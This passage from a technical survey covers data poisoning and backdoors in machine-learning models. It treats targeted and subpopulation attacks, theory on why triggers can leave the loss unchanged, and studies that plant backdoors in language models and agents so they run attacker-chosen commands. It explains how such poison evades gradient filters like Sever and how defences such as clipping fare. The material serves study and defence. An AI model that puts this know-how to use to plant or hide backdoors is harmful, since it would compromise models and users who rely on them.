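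The mean success rate was 78.94%. The attack worked in all eight runs for 58.67% of the pairs, and in three or fewer for 17.44%. The attacker in these tests knew the clean training set, the type of network and the training procedure. Xu and colleagues say that success drops severely when the attacker must use a substitute model.

These experiments show that ordinary training often produces models that get a chosen input wrong while their general accuracy stays high. None of the experiments used a gradient filter, so they do not show how often this kind of poison would get past Sever.

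### Which inputs are easy targets

The variation between targets matters to a defender because a bound on the average loss does not identify which inputs are at risk. Xu and colleagues propose several predictors of this risk that do not require running an attack.

The first is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), which is how often networks classify a test image correctly over the course of training. The researchers measured it by training 100 clean networks from different random starting points for 40 epochs (passes through the training data). An image has an EPA close to 1 if the networks got it right from early on in nearly every run. The researchers then attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each of the ten classes, using 72,000 training runs in total. For planes, the attack success rate was 47.28% on the high-EPA images and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones.

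Poisoning may not explain all of this gap. Clean networks often misclassify low-EPA images, and in 1,135 of the 9,000 image-class pairs, the clean model already predicted the attacker's class. Xu and colleagues removed these pairs when they tested their more detailed predictors.

Even among planes that the networks classified confidently, some were much easier to get misclassified as birds. In one group, with an average EPA of 0.996 and a final confidence in the correct class of 0.9985, attacks succeeded 47% of the time. Another group had a lower EPA, 0.925, but an even higher final confidence, 0.9999, and attacks on it succeeded 91% of the time. High confidence at the end of training therefore did not protect inputs to these networks, whereas a large enough margin in the strongly convex linear model guarantees that an input is safe.

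EPA requires the true label, but the dominant prediction score does not, because it counts how often the networks output their most frequent prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct.

Two other predictors depend on the class that the attacker wants. The first, the poisoning distance, is the size of the smallest single gradient step on the target with the false label that changes the model's prediction to that label. It resembles the margin divided by ‖x‖ in a linear model, which is the length of the smallest parameter change that can flip the prediction for x. The second applies the threshold τ to the parameters that this step produces, which gives a lower bound on the amount of poison needed to reach them.

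In eight of the ten image classes, the average poisoning distance was smaller for the easiest false label than for the hardest, as expected. The average τ was also smaller in eight classes. These differences were small compared with the spread among images. For planes, the average distances were 0.105 and 0.119, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04. The average values of τ ranged from 0.04% to 0.34%, so the 1% of poison used in the attacks exceeded the average threshold. This fits the high success rates, although exceeding τ does not guarantee success.

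The predictors are useful for ranking targets but unreliable for individual ones. In a random sample of 200 planes, the correlation between EPA and the success of the gradient-matching attack was only −0.14, compared with −0.51 for a different attack. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, EPA did not consistently predict success, and in one test the low-EPA images were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues suspect that their networks had learned this dataset too poorly for the training history to be informative.

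The amount of poison also mattered less for some targets than for others. For ten images with a high EPA, raising the share of poison from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%. Ten images with a low EPA were still vulnerable in 70% of runs when the share of poison was 0.1%. The corruption fraction ε, which sets the scale of the average guarantee, is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a particular image.

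### Changing labels to flip one prediction

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can change training labels but not the inputs, and who does not know how the victim trains the model. The paper defines robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test input the class the attacker wants.

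Deciding whether this number is below a given value is NP-complete, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. Gupta and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound instead. They get the lower bound by dividing the training set into small parts, solving the problem exactly for each part and adding up the results. They get the upper bound by training a classifier that is forced towards the wanted answer and counting the training labels it contradicts.

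Across 15 datasets, the method's average upper bound ranged from about 1% of the training labels for handwritten digits to 31% for loan applications. In one case, changing two labels in a training set of 1,404 examples was enough to make a linear classifier misclassify a handwritten 0 as a 4.

An attacker might need far fewer changes than these counts, because the definition requires the classifier to fit every label after the changes. The counts therefore also include examples that a linear classifier would get wrong without any attack. For a set of short film-review texts, the average upper bound was 1,758 of 6,920 labels, and many of these are probably ordinary errors.

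However, the existence of a suitable classifier does not mean that training will find it, which is the distinction behind the reachability objection. Gupta and colleagues changed the labels they had identified and retrained. The new classifier gave the wanted answer in at least 97% of cases on seven datasets, but in only 17% on the digits. The digits also had the lowest upper bound relative to the size of the training set.

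The lower bounds offer little assurance, since they averaged less than one label change on 11 of the 15 datasets. But in a census dataset with about 80,000 training examples, 5% of the test inputs had a lower bound above 500 label changes.

### Attacks on a whole group

An attacker can also target a group of inputs, such as all invoices or all reviews of one kind of film, which is broader than one chosen input but narrower than the whole distribution. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced attacks on such groups in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. The attacker wants errors inside the group and no change outside it. *Fragile Giants* (2024) distinguishes these attacks from targeted ones by their target, which is a distribution instead of a known set of samples. The attacker does not need to know the exact inputs in advance or alter them later.

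Jagielski and colleagues measure target damage, the rise in the error rate on unseen test data inside the targeted group, and collateral damage, the rise outside it. They form groups using annotations such as age and race, or by dividing the data into 100 clusters of similar examples. A cluster holds about 1% of the data on average, the same size as the group that fit within the allowance in the spam example. Their basic attack adds wrongly labeled examples from the targeted group. The attacker does not see the victim's training set but has data from the same distribution.

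With a large image network on CIFAR-10, 126 poisoned images, or about 0.5% of the training set, raised the error on one cluster by 74 percentage points. When the number of poisoned images equalled the number of training images in the cluster, accuracy on the five most affected clusters fell by an average of 61.6 points, while accuracy outside the targeted cluster fell by an average of 1.3 points. If each cluster is about 1% of the data, overall accuracy fell by roughly 1.9 points, mostly because of the losses outside the cluster. A developer without a clean model for comparison could easily mistake this drop for ordinary variation.

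The attack also worked on text, though less consistently. In a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy on the most affected cluster fell by 50.6 points when the attacker added two poisoned examples for every training example in the cluster. Accuracy outside the targeted cluster fell by less than one point. When the researchers retrained only the model's last layers, the same amount of poison lowered accuracy on the most affected cluster by 20.3 points, and smaller amounts had little effect.

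Inputs in the same cluster are also easier to attack together. Jagielski and colleagues used the method from *Witches' Brew* to attack sets of 30 chosen images at once, with 1% poison. The attack succeeded on 13.4% of the targets when all 30 came from one cluster, compared with 7.2% when they were random images of a single class. A plausible reason is that similar images have similar gradients, so one change to the parameters can affect many of them. Both rates are far below those for single targets, which suggests that adding unrelated targets greatly reduces an attack's success rate.

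Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learners cannot resist these attacks. They assume that the data consist of separate groups and that the learner labels each group using only the examples from that group. An attacker can then change how a small group is labelled by adding enough poisoned examples to outnumber the genuine ones. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the data, poison amounting to less than 2% of the training set is almost certain to be enough when the set is large. The assumption holds for nearest-neighbour methods, and some evidence suggests that neural networks behave similarly. It does not hold exactly for the networks in the experiments, since no group fell to zero accuracy even at the highest level of poison. The proof does not cover defences that use human judgement, such as carefully labelled test data for each group.

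The paper directly tests Sever on a network that classified faces by gender. The researchers gave Sever the exact number of poisoned examples and measured target damage with and without it, for four badly affected groups at each of three levels of poison. Sever reduced the damage in 11 of the 12 cases, sometimes to almost nothing. At the highest level, damage across the four groups ranged from 24 to 48 points without Sever and from 17 to 18 points with it.

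## Why a trigger can leave the average loss unchanged

A targeted attack usually raises the average loss slightly, because the chosen input belongs to the clean distribution. A backdoor can leave the average loss unchanged, since the inputs it affects need not occur in clean data.

### A direction that clean data never use

Suppose a linear model gives each input x the score w·x, and all clean inputs lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. Then some direction v of length 1 is perpendicular to every clean input, so v·x = 0 for each of them. In the spam filter, this happens when the vocabulary contains a word that no genuine message uses, such as a misspelling the attacker invented. The direction v then corresponds to that word's weight.

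Now add c·v to the weights, where c is any number. For a clean input the score becomes

(w + c·v)·x = w·x + c(v·x) = w·x

Every clean score stays the same, so the clean loss does too. The clean gradient also stays the same, because in a linear model the weights affect an example's gradient only through its score. An input with the trigger is x + v, and its score does change:

(w + c·v)·(x + v) = w·(x + v) + c

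With a large enough c, the filter passes any spam that contains the invented word.

Even if a better filter removed the error term from Sever's theorem and the learner found an exact minimum w* of the clean loss, w* + c·v would also be an exact minimum for every c. A theorem about the clean loss and its gradient cannot distinguish these vectors, even though one of them contains a backdoor and another does not. The exception for strongly convex losses does not apply, because the loss has zero curvature along v.

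### When clean data vary slightly along the trigger

Real data seldom lie exactly in a subspace. Suppose that in the linear regression from the previous section, with loss ½(w·x − y)², the clean inputs vary along v with a standard deviation of only 0.01. Adding 5v to the best weights w* moves each clean score by 5(v·x), which has variance 25 × 0.0001 = 0.0025. The mean loss therefore rises by half of that, 0.00125, while the noise alone contributes 0.5. The clean gradient at the new weights has length 5 × 0.0001 = 0.0005, compared with an allowance of 0.1 at ε = 1%. Yet a trigger that adds one unit of v to an input moves its score by 5.

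The trigger in this example is 100 standard deviations long. In general, if a trigger of k standard deviations is to move the score by b, the mean loss has to rise by

½(b/k)²

An attacker who kept the triggered inputs within 5 standard deviations of ordinary ones would have to raise the loss by 0.5, doubling it, to get the same effect. A bound on the average loss therefore limits backdoors whose triggers resemble ordinary variation, but it puts almost no limit on triggers far outside that range.

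Poisoned training can produce these weights. Suppose that a share ε of the training examples carry the trigger and have labels that are b too high. In a large sample, least-squares regression then moves the score of triggered inputs by

b · εk² / (1 + εk²)

which is 99% of b for k = 100 and ε = 1%. At the resulting weights, the model's errors on the poisoned examples are hardly larger than the noise on genuine ones. The poison raises the variance of the gradients along v from about 0.0001 to 0.01. That is a hundredfold increase, but genuine gradients have a variance of about 1 in the other directions, and Sever's threshold has to allow for the largest. The filter removes nothing and returns the backdoored model.

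### Room for a second classifier

Manoj and Blum turn the subspace example into a general condition. They study classification with two labels, where the learner picks a classifier from a class H that makes the fewest errors on the training set. H contains the true labelling rule h*, so at least one classifier in H makes no errors on clean data. The patch function, which adds the trigger, has to preserve the true label only for inputs that occur in clean data. If h* is linear with weights w*, adding a vector perpendicular to w* always preserves the label, as does adding any vector shorter than the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest clean input.

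The attacker picks a target label t, a patch function and a number m. They then draw m random clean examples of the other label, patch them, label them t and add them to the training set. This attacker is weaker than the one in the contamination model. The attack succeeds if two conditions hold:

- Some classifier in H makes no error on the clean and poisoned examples together.
- With high probability, the learner's classifier gives the label t to nearly all patched inputs of the other class, however many clean examples the learner has.

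Given enough clean examples, the same classifier also has a low clean error.

Whether such an attack exists depends on the memorization capacity of the problem. This is the largest number of separate sets of inputs to which classifiers in H can give any combination of labels, one label per set, while agreeing with h* on clean inputs with probability 1. Clean inputs fall into such a set with probability zero, because otherwise a classifier that mislabelled the set would disagree with h* on some clean data.

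Manoj and Blum prove that the attacker can succeed if the capacity, counting only sets that the permitted patches can produce, is at least one, and that no attack can succeed if it is zero. A capacity of ten allows ten backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label. The capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension of H.

A linear classifier with d features has a capacity of at least d − s when the clean data lie in a subspace of dimension s. If 100 of the 5,116 words in the Enron vocabulary never occurred in genuine mail and the other words were enough to separate the two classes, the filter could learn 100 independent backdoors.

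This room can remain even when clean data fill the whole input space. In another of Manoj and Blum's examples, the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a classifier may switch its label up to d times along the line. If the true rule switches only s times, the learner can use each pair of spare switches to flip the label of a single point, which has probability zero, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. The vulnerability here comes from a model that is more flexible than its task requires, rather than from features that the clean data leave unused, as in the linear case.

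### Why the number of poisoned examples matters

The number of patched examples that Manoj and Blum's theorem requires is on the order of

(VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / a

where a is the share of patched inputs on which the backdoor may fail and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The number of clean examples does not appear in the formula. An attacker with this many poisoned examples succeeds whether the clean set is ten times as large or a million times as large.

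The learner is in effect solving two separate problems. It learns to label clean inputs from the clean examples and patched inputs from the patched examples. Because the memorized set never occurs in clean data, even a million more clean examples would provide no evidence against the attacker's label. The learner generalises from the patched examples to new patched inputs as it would in any other task.

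This theorem explains why the clean data need not dilute the attack, but it is little help in estimating how many examples an attacker needs in practice. A linear filter with 5,116 features has a VC dimension of about that size, so for a 5% failure rate the formula gives roughly 100,000 poisoned emails, even with the hidden constant set to 1. That number covers the worst case over all problems, and a filter that only has to learn the weight of one invented word needs far fewer.

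The share of poison becomes important again when clean data vary along the trigger. In the regression example with a trigger of 100 standard deviations, the share has this effect:

| Share of poison | Shift in score, as part of what the attacker wants |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1% |

In this case the clean inputs contain some evidence that the label does not depend on v, and with enough clean inputs, that evidence outweighs the poison. If the clean data did not vary along v at all, the shift would be 100% for any positive share of poison. The protection from a larger clean dataset therefore depends on whether the additional data contain anything like the trigger.

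The attacker also may not need to know which directions the clean data leave unused, since Manoj and Blum show that a random direction works if the model has enough features. A random vector of length 1 in d dimensions has a component of length about √(s/d) inside the s-dimensional subspace of the clean data. With s = 100 and d = 1,000,000, this is 0.01. If every clean input lies further than that component's length from the true boundary, adding the vector cannot change a true label, so it is a valid trigger. Nearly all of the vector's length lies outside the subspace, where the learner can give it any weight. For a failure probability of δ and a margin of γ, the theorem requires d to be at least of order s·log(s/δ)/γ².

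### Problems that favour the defender

Some problems have no memorization capacity. Suppose the clean data cover a convex region, with a positive probability of landing in any small ball inside it, and the learner uses linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. Any two different boundaries have a wedge between them, and clean inputs fall into it with positive probability. A classifier that agrees with h* on almost all clean inputs must therefore agree with it everywhere in the region, apart from points exactly on the boundary, so no backdoor can satisfy Manoj and Blum's conditions.

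Zero capacity rules out backdoors that leave the clean loss exactly unchanged, but it still allows backdoors that raise it very slightly. Suppose one genuine message in a billion contains the attacker's mark. A filter that passes all marked spam then has a clean error of at most one in a billion instead of zero. The proof for the zero-capacity case excludes this filter by requiring a clean error below the probability of patched inputs in clean data, but no developer could measure an error that small. In the regression example, the clean data vary in every direction, and the backdoor still adds only 0.00125 to the clean loss.

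A large margin helps the defender. Manoj and Blum consider clean data that are perfectly separable with margin γ and a trigger that changes each input by at most γ. The learner looks for a weight vector of length at most 1/γ that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side of zero. They show that no such vector exists when the training set contains enough clean and patched examples.

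The proof compares a spam message with its patched copy. The original must score −1 or lower, and the copy, which the attacker labelled as good, must score +1 or higher. The scores must therefore differ by at least 2, but the inputs differ by at most γ, so the weight vector must be at least 2/γ long, which is twice the limit. Fitting both classifiers at once takes larger weights than the clean task requires.

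A training loss above zero warns the developer that something is wrong, but only if clean data would have allowed a perfect fit, which is rare with real email. The theorem does not identify the poisoned examples or establish whether the best permitted classifier has learned the backdoor. It also requires a trigger shorter than the margin, and a conspicuous phrase may well be longer. Manoj and Blum also relate learning a backdoor-free classifier to filtering the training set.

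A penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights also helps when poison is scarce. In the regression example, it acts like adding λ to the variance of the clean data along v. With λ = 0.001, the shift in score at 0.01% poison falls from 50% to about 8% of the shift the attacker wants, but at 1% poison it falls only from 99% to 90%.

### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Neural networks have no fixed list of features, but each layer applies a weight matrix to the vector it receives from the layer below, so the subspace argument can be repeated inside a layer. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) repeats it this way and derives a link to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly at test time to make a trained network make a mistake.

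They mainly study federated learning, in which many users train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results, but the theorem also applies to other settings. They use "backdoor" more broadly than Manoj and Blum, because the inputs that the attacker wants misclassified can be rare natural ones with no added trigger.

The theorem concerns a fully connected network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and with weight matrices of norm at most 1. It takes a finite set of clean examples and N backdoor inputs, each with a label that the attacker wants. There are two conditions:

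- For every backdoor input, a perturbation of length less than r makes the existing network output the attacker's label. In other words, the network has adversarial examples at these inputs.
- At some layer, the activation vectors of all the examples, clean and backdoor together, are linearly independent. None of them is a weighted sum of the others.

Under these conditions, there are new weights for that one layer that leave the output on every clean example unchanged and give the attacker's label on every backdoor input without any perturbation. The change in the weights has norm at most

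r√N / ρ

where ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of activation vectors. With r = 0.1, N = 100 and ρ = 10, for instance, a change of norm 0.1 is enough.

To prove this, Wang and colleagues look for a change in the layer's weights that has no effect on the activation vectors of clean examples but has the same effect on each backdoor input as the adversarial perturbation would. Linear independence guarantees that such a change exists. It lies in a flat direction for the clean examples, like c·v in the linear model. The theorem also gives a lower bound on the size of the change. This bound grows when a backdoor input and a clean input have nearly the same activations, which is one reason attackers prefer unusual inputs.

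Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which remains an open problem. The second condition limits this conclusion. Activation vectors can be linearly independent only if the layer has at least as many units as examples, so 50,000 training images would require 50,000 units. The theorem guarantees unchanged outputs only on a finite set of clean examples, so outputs on new clean inputs could differ. It also proves only that suitable weights exist. An attacker in federated learning may be able to send such weights to the server, but an attacker who can only supply data must get training to produce them.

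### How hard a backdoor is to detect

A developer who suspects a backdoor could look for an input on which the trained network f differs from the correct labelling function g. Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether f and g are equal on all inputs whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1 is NP-hard. They build a network that represents a logical formula, so that f and g differ on some input exactly when the formula can be made true. An efficient method for finding every backdoor would therefore solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science.

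Their second result concerns gradient-based searches and uses two networks that agree on all inputs except those in a region of exponentially small probability. One network outputs zero everywhere, and the other outputs zero except when the average of its n input coordinates exceeds a threshold. With n = 1,000, uniformly distributed inputs and a threshold of three quarters, a random input falls into that region with probability below 10⁻⁵⁴. (The published proof sketch uses a threshold of one half, which half of all inputs exceed.) Outside the region both networks have zero gradient, so a gradient search that starts from a random input has no direction to follow.

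Both results are about the worst case. NP-hardness means no efficient method is likely to work for every network, but one may still work for the triggers attackers use. The hardness result also counts any deviation from g as a backdoor, so the problem includes finding every ordinary mistake.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) reports a more favourable result for simple triggers. In its experiments, a backdoor activated when an input contained all of k given strings, with k between 1 and 10. The attacker trained on a sample of poisoned examples, and the defender tried to learn the trigger from a sample of labelled examples. The sample sizes ranged from 30 to 10,000 in six steps. For every k, the median sample size the attacker needed was either the same as the defender's or one step smaller. With ten strings, most runs did not reach the required accuracy within 10,000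 examples.

If a model can learn a trigger from a few hundred examples, a defender may therefore be able to learn it from a similar number. However, the experiment gave the defender correct labels. A developer who doesn't know what the trigger looks like must first find some inputs that activate it. The experiment used an existing search method to propose candidates, which worked on a model trained with 10,000 samples.

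### Near-constant counts in language models

Large language models are a good test of the claim about numbers because their clean datasets are enormous and an invented phrase hardly ever occurs in them. In the October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size. The researchers trained 72 models with 0.6, 2, 7 or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. They used three random seeds for each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents.

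To measure the backdoor, they compared the perplexity of the models' continuations of 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict and very high for gibberish. If the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was visibly damaged, and with 250 or 500 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

The runs with half and double data help separate the effect of dataset size from that of model size, since the two otherwise grow together. A larger model might learn faster from rare examples and so hide a dilution effect. According to Anthropic's account, the gibberish began after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in all three datasets, about 150 to 250 for the smallest model. In the two largest models it began after about 100 to 125. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold for a fixed model size, but there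 is no sign of dilution within that range.

Souly and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5% in their language-switching experiment. Attacks with the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, except when the poison was packed densely into a few training batches. The model then needed more poisoned examples, and the researchers suggest that it may have to take a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned data. On each of eight standard benchmarks, a backdoored model's accuracy was within one percentage point of the clean model's.

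In a third set of experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. However, the training data always contained as many harmful requests with refusals as poisoned examples, so the hundredfold increase was only in data with little bearing on the backdoor. Adding such data would not dilute the backdoor in the linear model either.

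*SilentCall* (2026) varies the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately in 161 runs that fine-tune Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to call software tools. The runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. A backdoor counted as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when poison made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by their share of poison. Near the threshold, the random seed decided the outcome. The benign examples kept the behaviour tied to the trigger, so an attacker who added more poison than benign data risked exposing the backdoor.

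The number 250 is specific to one simple behaviour, and this tool-calling backdoor needed several times as many examples. In all the experiments, though, the threshold depends much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data.

The linear model predicts a stronger effect of the share than this. In the regression example, the trigger must be about 1/√ε standard deviations long to achieve half of the intended shift. The share of poison fell by a factor of about 22 between the smallest and largest models of Souly and colleagues, which would require a trigger 4.7 times as strong. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a model with a single quadratic neuron and finds the same square-root law when the neuron cannot adapt its features to the data. When it can, the poison creates a detector for the trigger, and the required strength grows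 only with the fourth root of 1/ε. The trigger then needs to be only 2.2 times as strong, and clean accuracy is unaffected. The paper offers this as a mechanism for the near-constant count, although it still implies a weak dependence on the share. The analysis has not yet been extended to a full hidden layer.

### Whether the backdoor survives later training

After pretraining a language model, developers train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before they release it. This further training could remove a backdoor, and it did remove the ones that Souly and colleagues inserted during pretraining. According to Anthropic, it is also unclear whether the near-constant count holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as producing insecure code.

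A follow-up by Hu, Hu and colleagues, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), tests a more harmful behaviour and includes the training that follows pretraining. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, using only clean data for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice.

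They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt produced the malicious command. These are the results after all the training stages, for 0.1% poison and the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document:

| Model size | Trigger: file path containing a company's name | Trigger: rare string of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
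| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Hu and colleagues note that testing capability on clean inputs does not reveal the backdoor.

Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the attack look stronger than it is on a single attempt. If every prompt were equally likely to succeed, a chance of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% figure. The measure still suits an agent that encounters the trigger repeatedly. The attack also used much more poison than the one in the earlier study, about 100 million tokens compared with 420,000. At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.0005% or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still sometimes ran the command.

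Because all the models had the same amount of training data, these experiments separate the effect of model size from that of dataset size, and the larger models were clearly more vulnerable. For the same reason, the experiments do not test whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. File paths worked better as triggers than rare symbols, although such paths can occur in ordinary text. The agents also responded to paths that had not appeared in the poisoned data. A backdoor in a language model can therefore cover a family of ordinary-looking inputs, rather than only the single direction v in the linear example.

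Evidence from fine-tuning is more encouraging for the defender. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, but later preference training on clean data deactivated it. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the same type of preference training only reduced the backdoor's success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model from 92.0% to 91.3%. Their poison was introduced during pretraining, used far more text and taught a different behaviour, so it is unclear from this comparison which of these differences made the backdoor persist.

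## When filters remove the poison and when they miss it

Sever can return a backdoored model without violating its theorem, but it may still delete the poisoned examples first. In tests by Jagielski and colleagues, it reduced the damage to a targeted group in 11 of 12 cases, which the theorem does not guarantee. The theorem holds whether the filter removes all the poison or none of it, as long as any that remains has little effect on the mean gradient.

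### What makes poison visible

As Diakonikolas and colleagues note, poison has a large effect only if its gradients are large and aligned, and the filter checks for the variance that such gradients add. Suppose that genuine gradients have a variance of 1 in every direction and that 1% of the examples are poisoned, with gradients of length 30. If the poisoned gradients all point the same way, they raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 10 and move the mean by 0.3. If the attacker divides them equally among 100 perpendicular directions, they add only 0.09 to the variance in each, which hides them from the filter, but they also move the mean by only 0.03, a tenth as far.

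An attacker who wants to raise the overall error therefore cannot do much damage without making the poison detectable. The poison has to hold the model at parameters that the clean data push it away from. If the clean gradient there has length 0.5, poison that makes up 1% of the data needs a mean gradient 99 times as long to cancel it, which adds about 25 to the variance of the gradients. With a backdoor, however, if the clean data never contain the trigger, they do not push the model away from the attacker's label, so the poisoned examples can have very small gradients once the model has learned them.

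### Why the gradients vanish after training

For example, if an attacker adds marked spam labelled as good mail to the simple spam filter's training data, and each message has 100 different words, then each message's gradient has length 10p, where p is the spam probability the filter gives it. Before the filter has learned the mark, p might be 0.95, so the length is 9.5. Afterwards, p might be 0.02 and the length 0.2. If 1% of the training data is poison, these gradients add at most 0.9 to the variance in one direction before the filter has learned the mark, and at most 0.0004 afterwards.

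Sever computes gradients only after the learner has fitted the model, so it uses the second set and detects nothing. The theorem also holds because these poisoned gradients are small. At length 0.2, they contribute at most 0.002 to the mean, so the clean gradient is almost as small as the training gradient. As the model learns the backdoor better, the filter detects less and the bound becomes easier to satisfy.

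Something similar happened in the Enron experiments, although those attacks were indiscriminate. A support vector machine's loss and gradient are both zero on an example that it classifies correctly by a sufficient margin. Diakonikolas and colleagues plotted the scores in three successive rounds of filtering. In the first round, some of the poisoned emails had extremely high scores, while others scored zero because the model's predictions matched their labels. After the filter removed the high-scoring emails, the retrained model misclassified some of the zero-scoring ones, and their scores rose. By the third round, almost all the remaining poison had high scores.

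Repeated filtering worked here because the poison contradicted the genuine mail. As filtering removed poison, the genuine mail had more influence on the retrained model, whose predictions then differed from the remaining false labels. Backdoor examples need not contradict any genuine mail, so if a filter removes half of them, the retrained model may fit the other half as well as before. More rounds of filtering would then expose no more of the poison, although the Enron experiments did not test this.

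*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) measured both patterns directly. It compared the average gradients of poisoned and clean examples during training on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. In one test, the poison was 100 pictures of dresses with a coat overlaid, still labelled as dresses. These contradicted what the model learned from clean pictures. Their gradients were longer than the clean ones throughout training and pointed partly in the opposite direction.

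The other test used a backdoor. The researchers retrained a network that had already learned from clean pictures, using data in which 1% of the pictures had a white square in the corner and the label "coat". In the early epochs, the poisoned gradients were much larger than the clean ones. By the end of the 20 epochs, they were smaller, and the ratio of their length to that of the clean gradients had fallen towards zero. The cosine of the angle between the poisoned and clean gradients had also moved towards zero, which means they were nearly perpendicular. Hong and colleagues conclude that the new feature conflicts little with the features the model has already learned.

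A defender could therefore look for the poison early in training. The algorithm of Gao and colleagues, for example, robustly estimates the gradient at every step. This makes it more likely to catch a backdoor, but the poison still has to exceed the filter's tolerance. In the spam example, even the poison's early gradients add only 0.9 to the variance, while the threshold in Sever's proof is 12 if genuine gradients have a variance of 1.

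### Limiting gradients instead of removing examples

Hong and colleagues tested a defence that does not have to identify the poison. Before each update, it caps the length of every example's gradient (clipping) and adds random noise. The method comes from differential privacy, a field that limits how much any single example can influence a model. It can provide formal guarantees, but the researchers found some protection even at settings that gave no meaningful privacy.

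The targeted attacker knew the model's parameters and made small changes to training examples without changing their labels. The researchers chose 100 test inputs as targets and retrained a clean model on data that included the poison. An attack with a single poisoned example counted as successful if any one of the attacker's candidates made the model misclassify the target at any point during retraining. This criterion favours the attacker. The table gives some of the results, with the accuracy lost to the defence shown as a share of the clean model's accuracy.

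| Poisoned examples | Data and model | Defence | Attack success | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Purchase records, logistic regression | None | 47% | – |
| One | Purchase records, logistic regression | Clipping | 9% | under 10% |
| One | CIFAR-10, convolutional network | None | 50% | – |
| One | CIFAR-10, convolutional network | Clipping | 21% | 48% |
| One | CIFAR-10, convolutional network | Clipping and noise | 21% | 15% |
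| Several | Purchase records, logistic regression | Clipping | about 95% or more | about 1% |
| Several | Purchase records, logistic regression | Clipping and noise | 7% | 75% |

Clipping works well against a single poisoned example because it removes the advantage of a long gradient. In one attack that succeeded without the defence, the poisoned gradient was on average 7.5 times as long as the clean ones, and clipping with a little noise reduced this ratio to 1.1. But the clipped gradients of several poisoned examples can add up. The strictest clipping only raised the average number of poisoned examples needed for a successful attack from 1.1 to 5.4. Adding enough noise to stop most of these attacks also made the model useless.

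Clipping halved the damage from random label flipping, an indiscriminate attack. It did not help against the stronger attack that Steinhardt and colleagues designed, and at one setting it slightly increased the damage. None of these tests included a backdoor. The fading gradients in the white-square experiment suggest that clipping would mainly act early in training, before the model has learned the trigger.

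### Rare inputs in federated learning

In federated learning the server receives model updates instead of training examples, and some defences filter or clip these updates much as Sever filters gradients. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang and colleagues tested such defences against backdoors that target rare natural inputs, which they call edge-case backdoors.

The researchers tried five tasks:

- classifying small images, where aeroplanes of one airline should come out as trucks;
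- reading handwritten digits, where sevens from old Swedish church records should come out as ones;
- classifying ImageNet photographs, where people in certain traditional costumes should get an unrelated label;
- rating the sentiment of tweets, where praise of a certain film director should count as negative;
- predicting the next word in Reddit posts, where sentences about Athens should end negatively.

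The researchers report that, in simulations with 200 to 80,000 users, they could install the backdoors when 0.5% to 1% of users were hostile. The attack took longer when the attacker participated less often, but it still succeeded if training ran long enough.

The experiments compared five defences on the small images, the digits and the tweets, with an attacker taking part in one round out of ten. Norm clipping limits the size of each update. Krum keeps only the update closest to the others, and Multi-Krum keeps several such updates. The other two defences were the geometric median, which is a robust average, and small amounts of noise added to the combined model.

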